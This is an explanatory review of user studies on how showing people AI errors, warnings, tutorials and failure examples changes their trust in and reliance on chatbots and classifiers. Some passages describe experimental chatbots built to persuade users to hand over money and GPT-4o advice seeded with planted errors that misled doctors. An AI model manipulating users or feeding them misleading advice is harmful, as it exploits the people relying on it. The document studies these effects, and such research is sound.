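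Participants also had only their own judgement to check the advice against. According to Blanchard and colleagues, showing sources has reduced reliance on chatbots' incorrect answers more dependably than warnings have, probably because sources make checking easier.

### Warnings about invented evidence

Some warnings explain what kind of falsehood to expect. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested such warnings on 1,223 Americans. Participants read an article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to write one-sided or false arguments and then edited them, so the experiments measured how people respond to misleading text, not how often a model produces it.

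In the first experiment, some participants saw ChatGPT's standard notice after the article. The notice had no detectable effect on their trust in AI-generated information or their agreement with the article's claims. Others read a 174-word passage before the article explaining that AI systems absorb human biases and can produce false statements. They trusted AI-generated information less than participants who got no warning, but the article influenced both groups about equally.

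In the second experiment, the article cited invented experts and statistics. The warning was longer than in the first experiment and described this kind of failure, saying that AI tools make up statistics, quotations and studies and attribute them to real or fake experts. It again lowered trust. It also reduced agreement with the article's claims by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). A correction after the article significantly reduced agreement, by 0.36 standard deviations, but the two effects did not differ detectably. The second experiment therefore doesn't settle whether a specific warning works, although the first is good evidence that a vaguer one doesn't.

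Spearing and colleagues suggest that warned readers lacked the knowledge to find the flaws in the arguments. Readers who got both the warning and the correction did not agree with the claims detectably more than people who had never read them.

The correction resembles a failure example because readers saw an article under ChatGPT's name and then learned that much of its evidence was wrong. On its own, the correction did not detectably lower their trust in AI-generated information, but adding it to the warning lowered trust more than the warning alone did. People may treat one bad article as an isolated case unless they are told that the fault is common. Nobody read a second article, so it is unclear whether the correction would have helped readers spot another invented professor. The study also didn't include an accurate persuasive article, which would have shown whether warned readers became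 too sceptical of true claims.

### Screenshots of false answers

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) is the most direct test of concrete false answers, and one of the smallest. In the study, 36 Estonian students in their last year of school solved eight mathematics puzzles, and for each one they saw an answer from GPT-4o and decided whether to use it. Puppart and Aru chose the puzzles so that four of the answers were right and four were wrong but looked convincing.

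Beforehand, 17 students read a short general description of ChatGPT. The other 19 read a longer text that also explained how ChatGPT works, what its limitations are and how to use it well, with screenshots of hallucinations and other failures.

| | General description | Longer text with screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Used a wrong answer (over-reliance) | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected a right answer (under-reliance) | 19.1% | 36.8% |

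The rise in under-reliance was statistically significant, but the fall in over-reliance was not. Students who read the general description used right answers 25 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with about 14 points for students who read the longer text. On these figures, the longer text made students trust the chatbot less and, if anything, made them less selective about which answers they used.

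With so few students, though, the true effect on over-reliance could be anything from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13. Puppart and Aru also excluded five students who had skimmed the longer text in under 30 seconds, which may have left that group with more careful students than the other. They did not test the screenshots separately from the rest of the text, so the added distrust may have come from the description of ChatGPT's limitations. Students who read the longer text didn't feel detectably better informed about those limitations than the others, which suggests that they learned little new from either the description or the screenshots.

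Doubting an answer also did little to help students who could not solve the puzzle themselves. Across both groups, students rejected a wrong answer 69 times and then chose the right one in 22 of those cases (32%). Guessing among the four remaining options would have been right 25% of the time.

Outside the laboratory, lawyers have had a well-known failure example since June 2023, when an American court sanctioned lawyers over a filing with citations that ChatGPT had made up. Blanchard and colleagues cite a public database that had recorded 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by May 2026. Awareness of the problem has clearly not eliminated it. But many more people now use chatbots for legal work, so we can't tell from the count whether the publicity made each user more careful.

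### Practice in questioning a chatbot

Lessons that include practice have had better results than reading alone. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied a two-hour workshop for French pupils aged about 13 to 15. Pupils learned how language models produce text and why they make mistakes, and discussed common problems in the models' outputs as a class. In small groups, they then predicted whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary. The workshop therefore included failure examples in the class discussion and in any poor answers the pupils got themselves.

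Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. The chatbot was usually GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed, but the pupils did not know this.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
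| Asked a follow-up question after using an incomplete prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Average score for final answers (out of 20) | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The pupils' behaviour changed, but their answers to a questionnaire about AI barely did. With the warnings about invented evidence, by contrast, attitudes to AI shifted more clearly than beliefs about the topic. Judged by a trust questionnaire alone, the warnings would have seemed more effective than the workshop.

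Workshop pupils also became somewhat more selective. Among pupils who used the suggested prompt, those who had attended the workshop distinguished more sharply between the chatbot's answers to complete and incomplete prompts when judging whether the answers were correct. The evidence that they became more selective about the prompts themselves is weaker. Acceptance of suggested prompts fell more for incomplete prompts than for complete ones, but the difference between the two falls was not significant, so pupils may partly have become less willing to accept any suggestion.

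Clerc and colleagues could not assign pupils to the groups at random, so they assigned whole classes according to the timetable. The groups may have differed in scientific ability from the start. In addition, 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test, and the researchers did not test the discussion of errors separately from the practice. Still, the result fits the spacecraft experiment of 2008, in which operators who had experienced missed alarms checked more than operators who had only heard that the aid could fail. A follow-up question takes little effort, as did the operators' checks.

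*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of lesson, in which participants played the part of a language model in training. They predicted the next word of a text, imitated sample answers and chose the better of two responses. Short explanations covered ideas such as hallucination, and some exercises showed stereotyped or manipulative text. Examples of bad output were a small part of the lesson, and many concerned bias or persuasion rather than factual error. A comparison group watched a video on the history of AI.

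The 274 participants then talked to a chatbot based on GPT-4o that asked for a charity donation, asked for money without giving a cause, or promoted a particular hotel. The lesson reduced the odds that the chatbot would succeed by 42%, although the true reduction could be from 4% to 65%. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, so a general loss of trust doesn't explain why the group that took the lesson was harder to persuade.

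The lesson changed people's behaviour but did not necessarily improve their reliance decisions. Giving to charity is not an error, yet the chatbot's success rate fell in the charity conversations as well as in the others. Fan and colleagues see a sign of selectivity because, among people who paid, those who had taken the lesson gave more to the charity and less to the chatbot with no cause. However, these comparisons leave out everyone who refused to pay, and the lesson affected how many people refused. The people who paid in the two groups may therefore have differed in other ways, such as generosity.

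Lessons can also teach people which kinds of question not to leave to a chatbot. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) gave Australian adults without a university education a short animation or a set of images about using ChatGPT for health questions. On a five-point scale, their intention to ask it higher-risk questions averaged 2.42 after the animation and 2.69 after the images, compared with 3.12 in a control group. Their intention to ask lower-risk questions did not change detectably. A lesson should have this kind of selective effect, but the researchers measured only what people intended to do.

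Wrong AI advice can mislead people even after long training. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. Those whose version gave advice with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose version gave sound advice. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether they would have done worse.

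### Explaining why a system errs

Several of these lessons explained why AI systems make mistakes as well as warning that they do. Such explanations can raise or lower trust. Spearing and colleagues explained that AI absorbs bias and invents evidence, and trust fell. In 2003 experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, students used a decision aid to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs. Explaining why the aid might err restored the trust that students had lost because of its errors, and it raised both trust and reliance even when the aid did not warrant them.

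The difference may come from what people had already seen. The students knew that the aid made errors, so the explanation could make those errors seem understandable and less worrying. Readers of the warnings about AI had not yet seen an error in the experiment, so the explanation mainly gave them a reason for concern. A lesson that shows a chatbot's invented citation and then explains it could have either effect.

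An explanation may also help users decide what to check, whatever its effect on their trust. A user who learns that chatbots may invent references can look up each reference before using it. Learning that a chatbot predicts likely words is less useful, because the chatbot produces correct and false answers in the same way.

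## Hotel reviews and cooking videos: early and over-represented errors

Users can infer from a set of examples how often the AI fails, as well as where. If a tutorial contains four correct outputs and four wrong ones, users may decide that half of all outputs are wrong. The order may matter too, if the first examples affect how people judge the rest. Both problems could explain why worked failure cases lowered reliance without making it more appropriate in the 2024 experiment by He and colleagues.

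### Eight verdicts, four of them wrong

In that experiment, 234 people judged whether hotel reviews came from real guests or from people who had never stayed at the hotel. They first answered alone, then answered again after seeing the AI's verdict with ten highlighted words. They did this for ten reviews, worked through another eight, and finished with ten more. The researchers made the AI right on eight reviews in each batch of ten, so the results reflect participants' behavior rather than a particular model's performance. Participants were not told how accurate the AI was.

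The eight reviews in the middle were a lesson for 177 of the participants, who marked whether the AI's verdict was right and corrected any highlighted word that seemed to point the wrong way. After each review, they learned whether the verdict was right and which highlights they should have changed. Four of the eight verdicts were wrong, so the lesson contained four failure examples. The other 57 participants judged the same eight reviews in the usual way and got no feedback.

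| Participants who took the lesson | Ten reviews before | Ten reviews after |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 67% | 63% |
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 68% | 66% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 34% | 28% |
| RAIR | 38% | 30% |
| RSR | 64% | 61% |

The fall in accuracy was statistically significant. Someone who always followed the AI would have scored 80%. People became more reluctant to take the AI's advice, but they did not get better at rejecting its wrong advice, since RSR also fell slightly. RSR is imprecise here because each person saw only two wrong verdicts per batch. The two ratios add up to 102% before the lesson and 91% after it. Random choices would give 100%, so there is no sign that people could tell good advice from bad at either point.

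Participants could learn little from the lesson because the researchers chose at random which of the eight verdicts would be wrong, so the errors had no pattern to look for in later reviews. At best, they could have learned to check the highlighted words against a list of tips that everyone had received. One tip was that fake reviews dwell on things outside the hotel, like a husband or a business trip.

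### Was it anchoring?

To test whether the order of the lesson mattered, He and colleagues showed one group the AI's correct verdicts first, another the wrong ones first, and a third both in random order. RAIR fell most in the group that saw the wrong verdicts first, from 43% to 29%. The researchers suggest that an early look at the AI's weaknesses anchored people to a low opinion of it.

But that group had started unusually high, presumably by chance, since all the groups had done the same work up to then. It ended at almost the same level as the three lesson groups combined, which averaged 30%. Order had no statistically significant effect on how much reliance changed or on its final level.

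The researchers see a hint of an order effect in how many people did very well on the last ten reviews without copying the AI every time. Of the 60 people who saw the correct verdicts first, 14 did this, compared with 9 people in each of the other two lesson groups. Chance could easily produce this gap. Of the 57 people who took no lesson, 11 also did this, more than in two of the lesson groups.

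The lesson may not have caused the drop in reliance, because the change did not differ significantly between people who took the lesson and people who did not. Reliance may have fallen in every group. The session took 51 minutes on average instead of the expected 30, and tired participants may have stopped giving the AI's verdicts much thought. The lesson may still have contributed, since the researchers had planned for enough participants to detect a moderate difference between groups, not a small one.

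After each batch, participants estimated how many of the AI's ten verdicts had been right, and these estimates also barely changed. The lesson groups' average was 6.0 before the lesson and 5.9 after it. The published averages imply that the estimate in the group without a lesson rose from about 5.3 to 5.5. If a bad first impression had anchored people, the lesson groups' estimates should have dropped noticeably.

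Participants therefore underrated the AI before anyone had shown them an error. They may have judged it by how often it agreed with them, as people did in Lu and Yin's speed-dating experiment. If a participant is right on 60% of reviews and the AI on 80%, and their errors are independent, they agree on 56% of reviews (both right on 48%, both wrong on 8%). A participant who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would therefore estimate the AI's accuracy at 5.6 out of 10, close to the estimates people gave.

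### The cost of a half-wrong sample

The lesson was a poor guide to an AI that erred one time in five, though the experiment doesn't establish that the lesson harmed anyone. A random sample of eight reviews would include four or more errors only about one time in 18. Anyone who took the eight reviews as typical would reasonably conclude that the AI was much less accurate than it was.

When there are only two possible answers, an AI that is right half the time is no better than guessing. A user who is right on 60% of reviews and believes the AI is right on only 50% would reasonably ignore it. But the AI is right on 80%, so this user is 20 percentage points less accurate than if they always followed it. The participants already underestimated the AI, so they needed to learn that it was more accurate than they thought.

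A developer could avoid this by showing errors in their true proportion, but the number of cases quickly becomes unmanageable as errors get rarer. Four failure examples would need 16 correct outputs alongside them for an AI that errs 20% of the time, and about 129 for one that errs 3% of the time. A sample in which half the outputs are wrong also misleads more as the AI improves. It overstates the error rate by a factor of 2.5 for the first AI and about 17 for the second.

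Showing users more errors than they will meet in practice can help them learn what distinguishes those errors. Medical researchers studying what distinguishes patients with a rare disease often compare similar numbers of people with and without it, because a random sample would contain too few patients. They know that their sample doesn't show how common the disease is. Users could learn from a balanced sample in the same way if the developer said that errors were over-represented and gave the real rate. The lessons on road images did something similar by stating the AI's accuracy for each group of cases. The hotel-review lesson gave no such figure, and its random errors had nothing distinctive to learn, so it could mislead users about how often the AI was wrong without helping them recognize its errors.

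### Carrots before pineapples

In the hotel-review lesson, the order of good and bad outputs made no detectable difference. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) found that order did matter when people saw the outputs as they worked (*Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*).

In the cooking-video study, 110 students checked whether kitchen staff were following rules, such as one that carrots may be cut only on rectangular boards. They had 30 videos and a tool that let them search for an action, an object and a place, and sorted the videos into matches and non-matches. The tool used a real model built on GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network published in 2015. Four of the rules involved things the model recognised well, such as carrots, and four involved things it recognised badly, such as pineapples. About half the students started with the rules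 involving things it recognised well, and the rest started with the other four.

Students who saw the model's weaknesses first made fewer errors in judging the rules. The reported statistics imply a difference of about half a standard deviation. But these students also underestimated how well the model recognised carrots and its other strong items, by about half a standard deviation relative to the other group, and were less sure of their estimates. The two groups did not differ detectably in their estimates for the weak items or in their predictions of whether the model would match particular video frames. Those predictions were right only about 60% of the time, when guessing would have scored 50%.

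So the students with the lower opinion of the model did better work. This makes sense because they could check what they doubted by watching the videos, just as the plant operators could check what they doubted, while people judging hotel reviews had no such check. Early errors may therefore help people who can check the AI's output and harm people who can't, even if both groups end up underrating the AI.

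Nourani and colleagues believe that students who saw the model's strengths first relied on it too much, though the evidence is indirect. Those students reported using the model's explanations more, but the researchers analyzed each student's three ratings as if they came from three different people, which makes a chance difference look more reliable than it is. The tool's logs showed no detectable difference in how many searches the two groups made.

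Tiredness could also explain the errors. Students who saw the weaknesses first worked through the most laborious rules while they were fresh, whereas the others reached them at the end. Separate error counts for the two kinds of rule would help distinguish tiredness from anchoring, but the researchers report only a total. A later article, *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (2022), reports the same experiment with the same students, so it isn't a replication.

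### Larger tests of order

*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments that found much weaker effects. Participants saw heavily blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it somewhere better. The classifier did not exist, and the researchers had placed the boxes themselves.

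In the first experiment, 359 people judged 40 photographs, and 60% of the classifier's boxes were right. One group saw most of the errors in the first half, another saw most of them in the second half, and a third saw them spread evenly. Order mattered only for wrong boxes on difficult photographs. In those cases, the final boxes of people who saw most of the errors early overlapped the classifier's wrong box by 19% on average, compared with 24% in each of the other groups. They were slightly less swayed by bad advice, with no matching loss on good advice. The three groups rated the classifier's accuracy and trustworthiness almost identically.

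The second experiment had 354 new participants and two sessions. In the first session, the classifier was right on 40%, 60% or 80% of the photographs, depending on the group. The researchers then told everyone that they were updating the model, and in the second session every group saw the same photographs with 60% of the boxes right. People's agreement with the classifier in the second session did not depend on its accuracy in the first.

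Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people reset their expectations when they hear about an update. If so, a failure example for an old version may do little lasting damage to trust in a new one, provided users know the model has changed. However, every group heard about the update, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without the announcement.

The task differed from the kitchen search in ways that could explain the weaker effect. People could correct each output directly, and they did not choose which outputs to inspect. They could also see a large share of the errors themselves, at least in the easier photographs, so they had less need to rely on a general impression of the classifier.

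### One mistake in 14 images

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) found that an error at the end of a session damaged trust more than one at the start. They had 364 people watch a simulated classifier label 14 images, either to spot military security risks or to protect children from harmful pictures on social media. Some people saw no errors. The others saw one false alarm, which was either serious or minor and came first, last or somewhere in between.

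Participants then rated their trust on a five-point scale. The average was 2.72 when a serious error came last and 3.35 when a minor one did. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Errors at the start reduced trust less. Some people who saw the classifier fail on a social media image at the start said its later successes had persuaded them to trust it.

People gave their ratings right after the last image, so those who saw a late error did not see the classifier recover. Their low ratings may reflect a fresh memory of the error that would soon have faded. The experiment measured only trust, so it is unclear whether anyone would have relied on the classifier differently.

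Freel and colleagues conclude that people are less forgiving when the stakes are high. In the military setting, trust was a statistically significant 0.85 points lower after a late serious error than after no error. In the social media setting, it was 0.55 points lower, which was not significant. But each version of the experiment had only about 23 participants, and the two drops are not clearly different from each other. The overall analysis found no significant effect of the setting.

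Users see a failure example in a tutorial or model card before they use the AI, and they normally see many correct outputs afterwards. On this evidence, the example should reduce trust less than an error at the end of a session. Its severity still matters, because people have good reason to check an AI more carefully if its errors are dangerous, even if they are rare. But the most shocking failure a developer can find doesn't show how often the AI fails, and users may assume it does.

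### Five confident errors

A run of errors can have a longer effect than a single one, especially if the AI expressed high confidence. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, studied this with a betting game. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence. For each question, they judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment, and then learned the outcome. The questions were about invented facts, so the stated confidence was the only useful clue.

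The AI's confidence was a good clue to whether it was right. The AI was normally right 70% of the time, with a confidence between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. Someone who accepted every answer above 45% would have been correct about 91% of the time. People who saw only normal questions were correct 89% of the time.

Another group saw ten normal questions, then five wrong answers given with at least 70% confidence, then 45 more normal questions. They judged 78% of the answers correctly and bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the first group. After the errors, they won 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 cents for people who had seen none. The researchers also varied the number of confident errors.

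| Confident errors | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Correct judgements, up to question 40 | Correct judgements, after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

One confident error did not significantly reduce bets. After three or more, bets stayed low until the end of the game, at least 25 questions later. People's judgement recovered more than their bets did. Those who saw nine confident errors went from 72% correct to 84%, although they kept betting cautiously.

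Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the bets as a measure of trust in the AI. But participants bet on their own verdict, which could be that the AI was wrong, so a low bet may instead mean that they were unsure how to read the confidence figure. Caution was also reasonable, because the figure had misled them several times in a row and they couldn't know that it wouldn't happen again.

The confident errors had much the same drawback as the half-wrong sample of hotel reviews. Users need to know that an AI can be confidently wrong, but seeing five such errors in a row makes the problem look common. In the game, the AI's confidence figure was as useful after these errors as before, but people used it less well.

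### When people misjudge themselves

Whether someone should follow an AI depends on their own accuracy as well as the AI's. In the hotel-review experiment, the quarter of participants with the lowest scores on the first ten reviews most needed the AI's help, but they put the AI at only 4.7 out of 10, while the quarter with the highest scores put it at 6.9. Participants' opinions of the AI may have affected their scores, though, because those who thought highly of it presumably followed it more, which would have helped them score higher.

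He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, tried to correct people's views of their own ability. They gave 249 people multiple-choice logical reasoning questions, with advice from an AI set up to be right on four questions out of six. People who overestimated their own score relied on the AI less than people who judged themselves accurately. Psychologists call the tendency of less competent people to overrate themselves the Dunning–Kruger effect.

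Some participants took a four-question tutorial between two batches of six questions. If they got a tutorial question wrong, they saw the right answer, an explanation of it and why their choice was wrong. The AI's advice was wrong on two of the four questions, so the tutorial showed participants the AI's mistakes as well as their own.

The tutorial made people's estimates of their own performance more accurate. Those who had overrated themselves then relied on the AI more appropriately, but those who had underrated themselves relied on it less appropriately and got significantly fewer answers right. Across all participants, the improvements in reliance and accuracy were small and not statistically significant.

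An invented example shows how one lesson can have opposite effects. Two people each answer half the questions correctly, the AI answers two thirds correctly, and neither person can tell which of the AI's answers are wrong.

| | Overrates herself | Underrates himself |
|---|---|---|
| Own accuracy, as believed before the tutorial | 80% | 30% |
| AI's accuracy, as believed before the tutorial | 60% | 60% |
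| Whose answer wins when they disagree | Her own | The AI's |
| Right answers before the tutorial | 50% | 67% |
| Own accuracy, as believed afterwards | 50% | 50% |
| AI's accuracy, as believed afterwards | 50% | 50% |
| Whose answer wins when they disagree | Either, at random | Either, at random |
| Right answers after the tutorial | 58% | 58% |

The man underrated himself, but this did no harm because it led him to follow an AI that was better than he was. The tutorial corrected his opinion of himself and lowered his opinion of the AI, so he began to overrule it. He et al. similarly suggest that the tutorial may have given people who had underrated themselves the illusion of being better than the AI.

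The over-represented errors matter here too, because if the tutorial had shown the AI being right on two thirds of the questions, both people would have followed it. The woman would have gained 17 percentage points and the man would have lost nothing. A tutorial that gives users an accurate view of themselves also needs to show them how accurate the AI is.

Chance could explain part of the real result. Someone who makes several lucky guesses in a batch of six will score higher than they expected, and so appear to underrate themselves. Their luck probably won't last, so their score will tend to fall in the next batch whatever happens in between. An unlucky person will look overconfident and then tend to improve. Comparing scores before and after the tutorial can't separate this effect from the tutorial's own effect. To separate them, researchers need to compare people who took the tutorial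 with people who misjudged themselves just as much but didn't take it.

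## Diagrams and test questions: what people infer from one error about other tasks

Someone who catches a chatbot in an arithmetic mistake must decide whether to trust it with a tenancy agreement or a recipe.

Predicting from one error how someone will do on other tasks is easier with a human colleague, because a person who fails at something simple will usually fail at harder things of the same kind. General-purpose models often fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at ones people find hard, a pattern researchers call a jagged frontier. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gives an extreme example. Three people averaged 96.1% on its 85 visual puzzles, which included counting regions in an image. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, although Fable 5 did very well on tests of reasoning and programming. Someone who stopped using Fable 5 to write code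 because it miscounted regions would be making a mistake.

### From one answer to the next

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected 18,972 examples of how people use a language model's answer to one question to predict whether it will answer another correctly. Each participant estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate. The questions came from 79 sets, on subjects from law to logic puzzles. The researchers did not name a model, so the estimates reflect what people expect of language models in general.

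For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used it to pick most of the later pairs. When they ran the final predictor on 10,000 random pairs, the average predicted chance of a changed estimate was 46% if the first answer was wrong and 32% if it was right. Both figures are probably too high, because they had trained BERT on pairs chosen to change minds. But participants' own responses showed the same gap, so people seem to infer more about other questions from an error than from a correct answer.

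People also seem to carry errors from one subject to another. Vafa and colleagues tested several predictors on 492 further pairs of questions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A predictor that used only whether the two questions came from the same set scored 0.68 after right answers but 0.56 after wrong ones. BERT, which could also use the wording of the questions, scored 0.78 after wrong answers. People's reactions to errors therefore followed a pattern, but it depended on something other than the subject.

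How easy the failed task looks may affect how much people infer from an error about other tasks. In one of the researchers' examples, a wrong answer to a basic question about colour made people more likely to revise their estimate for a complex chemistry question, while a right answer made little difference. One participant explained, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question". The plant operators, by contrast, applied what they learned from a missed alarm only to alarms, but they had also seen the same aid diagnose faults correctly.

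### A better model with less predictable errors

Vafa and colleagues argue that a model can be at least as good as another on every question and still serve its users worse. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. There are ten questions of each kind. A user who understands the first model gives it only the arithmetic and gets ten right answers. A user who has seen the second model succeed at multivariable calculus may give it all 30 questions and get 20 right and ten wrong. The second user is worse off if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

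To see how well people anticipate the errors of real models, the researchers scored each model on

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it did not, b is the user's belief that it would be right (as estimated with BERT), and α is the weight on wrong answers. They divided the total by the highest possible score. A high α suits tasks such as medical advice, where a user should rely on the model only when nearly certain. With α = 1, OpenAI's GPT-4 had the best score of eight models, at 0.569. With α = 99 it had the worst, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a far weaker model, had the best, at 0.392.

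The researchers conclude that more capable models can do worse where mistakes are costly, but the evidence is thin. When α is very large, the score is close to users' average doubt about the answers the model got wrong. On those answers, users' estimated belief that the model would be right was a little over 60% for both GPT-4 and Alpaca. The scores come from 500 sampled pairs and are given without a margin of error, so the small gap between the two models could be chance.

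The score also doesn't account for how many errors each model makes. If users accepted 60% of wrong answers from either model, they would accept 12 wrong answers per hundred questions from a model that made 20 errors, and 36 from one that made 60. Part of the gap may come from the procedure. A better model is more likely to get the first question right, which raises people's expectations for the second question even if the model gets that one wrong.

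A failure example would lower those expectations, but not necessarily for the right questions. Llama-2, a 2023 model from Meta, correctly worked out which position a football player held after a series of swaps. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve a nearly identical problem, which it got wrong. When a model's results differ between such similar questions, one success or failure is a poor guide to how it will do on the next question.

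### Judging AI by what people find hard

In a small follow-up with chemistry and logic questions, Vafa and colleagues found that people were better at predicting other people's answers than a language model's. One explanation, from Dreyfuss and Raux's *Human Learning about AI* (2024), is that people assume tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI. People seem to make a similar assumption when predicting choices. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people's predictions of GPT-4o's choices were closer to human choices than to the model's own.

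People who assume that an AI struggles with the same questions as humans will lose more confidence when it fails an easy question than when it fails a hard one. The same reasoning applies to a student who is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. Strong students get 99% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones right, while weak students get 80% and 40%. A teacher who knows nothing else should expect this student to get 55% of hard questions right. If the student fails a hard question, the estimate should fall to 50%. If the student fails an easy one, it should fall to 41%, because strong students almost never do that. But if an AI's errors have nothing to do with human difficulty, failing an easy question is no more informative than failing a hard one. A user who judges the AI like a student will then lose too much confidence after an easy failure.

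In August 2023, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, Dreyfuss and Raux gave it 414 multiple-choice questions from international school mathematics tests. It answered 82% correctly, and its error rate was about the same on questions nearly everyone could answer as on questions most people got wrong.

In an experiment that December, 809 people estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved a hard problem, saw its right or wrong answer to another problem, and estimated again. A wrong answer to an easy problem lowered their estimates about 5 percentage points more than a wrong answer to a hard one, based on the reported trend. The difference was about 11 points when a separate group judged a person instead, so people only partly applied human standards to ChatGPT. Difficulty mattered more after right answers. A right answer to a hard problem raised estimates for ChatGPT about 13 points more than a right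 answer to an easy one.

People can keep this assumption through much more experience than this. In another experiment, 117 people assigned each of 60 problems to a random person or an AI, and saw whether their choice had solved it. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones. When the researchers presented the AI as a human-like assistant called Morgan, 55% of participants settled on this policy and 34% gave everything to the AI. When they presented it as a "black box", the figures were 73% and 15%.

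The result was less clear in a larger first sample, where the black-box presentation reduced the share of people who gave every problem to the AI but did not increase the share who chose the best policy. The researchers suspected that people had misjudged which problems were hard, so they told the 117 later participants which problems came from grade school and which from high school.

Overconfidence in the AI was also the less harmful mistake in this case. On ten problems of each kind, the best policy produces an average of 14.4 right answers, compared with 13.2 from giving every problem to the AI and 10.1 from giving every problem to people. Someone who stopped using the AI entirely after seeing it fail on an easy problem would therefore lose 4.3 right answers on average, over three times the 1.2 lost by relying on it for everything.

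Dreyfuss and Raux also showed people concrete failures, though without the right answers. Their 905 participants, all parents or expectant parents, each saw five real exchanges with a parenting chatbot called Dewey. The first three answers were useful and the last two were useless. In one group, the useless answers came from understandable misreadings of the question, while in the other they were bizarre. For example, when a parent asked which brand of car seat to buy, the understandable answer gave advice on where in the car to install the seat, and the bizarre one gave advice on brands of baby food. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless.

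The bizarre answers lowered people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy 80% more than the understandable ones did. Afterwards, 39% of the people who had seen bizarre answers chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who had seen understandable answers. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used the chatbot.

The researchers consider this an overreaction, because most of Dewey's answers were useful. Bizarre errors are also the easiest for users to catch. A parent who asked about car seats will notice an answer about food, but may not notice a plausible answer that is wrong. A developer who picks the strangest failures as examples could therefore drive some users away without preparing the rest for errors they might miss.

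### Bids for a diagram tool

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected errors on easy tasks to reduce reliance more than errors on hard ones. They showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, each with three to seven connected boxes. The researchers made the tool fail on one, three or five of the diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex.

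Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with prompts they wrote themselves. Each correct diagram earned them $0.50. A random draw set the price of each try, and participants bought the try at that price only if they had bid at least as much. It therefore made sense to bid exactly what they thought a try was worth. Someone who expected the tool to succeed half the time should have bid $0.25.

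| Errors in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of a try at that error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

People bid less after seeing more errors, but their bids fell much less than the tool's value did. Those who saw only one error bid well below what a try was worth, perhaps because they doubted their own prompts or disliked risking money. Average bids were $0.23 after errors on simple diagrams and $0.25 after errors on complex ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

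This result doesn't rule out an effect of the size that Dreyfuss and Raux found in the mathematics experiment. If an easy failure lowers the expected chance of success by 5 percentage points more than a hard one, it should lower a bid for a $0.50 reward by about 2.5 cents more. The diagram data are compatible with a difference of up to about 3 cents.

The experiments also differed in how hard the tasks were for people and in what people saw. Many of the hard mathematics problems were beyond most participants, but most people could draw even a seven-box diagram with a little time. In the mathematics experiment, people saw one answer and had to guess what it implied. In the diagram experiment, they saw ten attempts and a summary of how many had failed, so they had less need to use difficulty as a clue.

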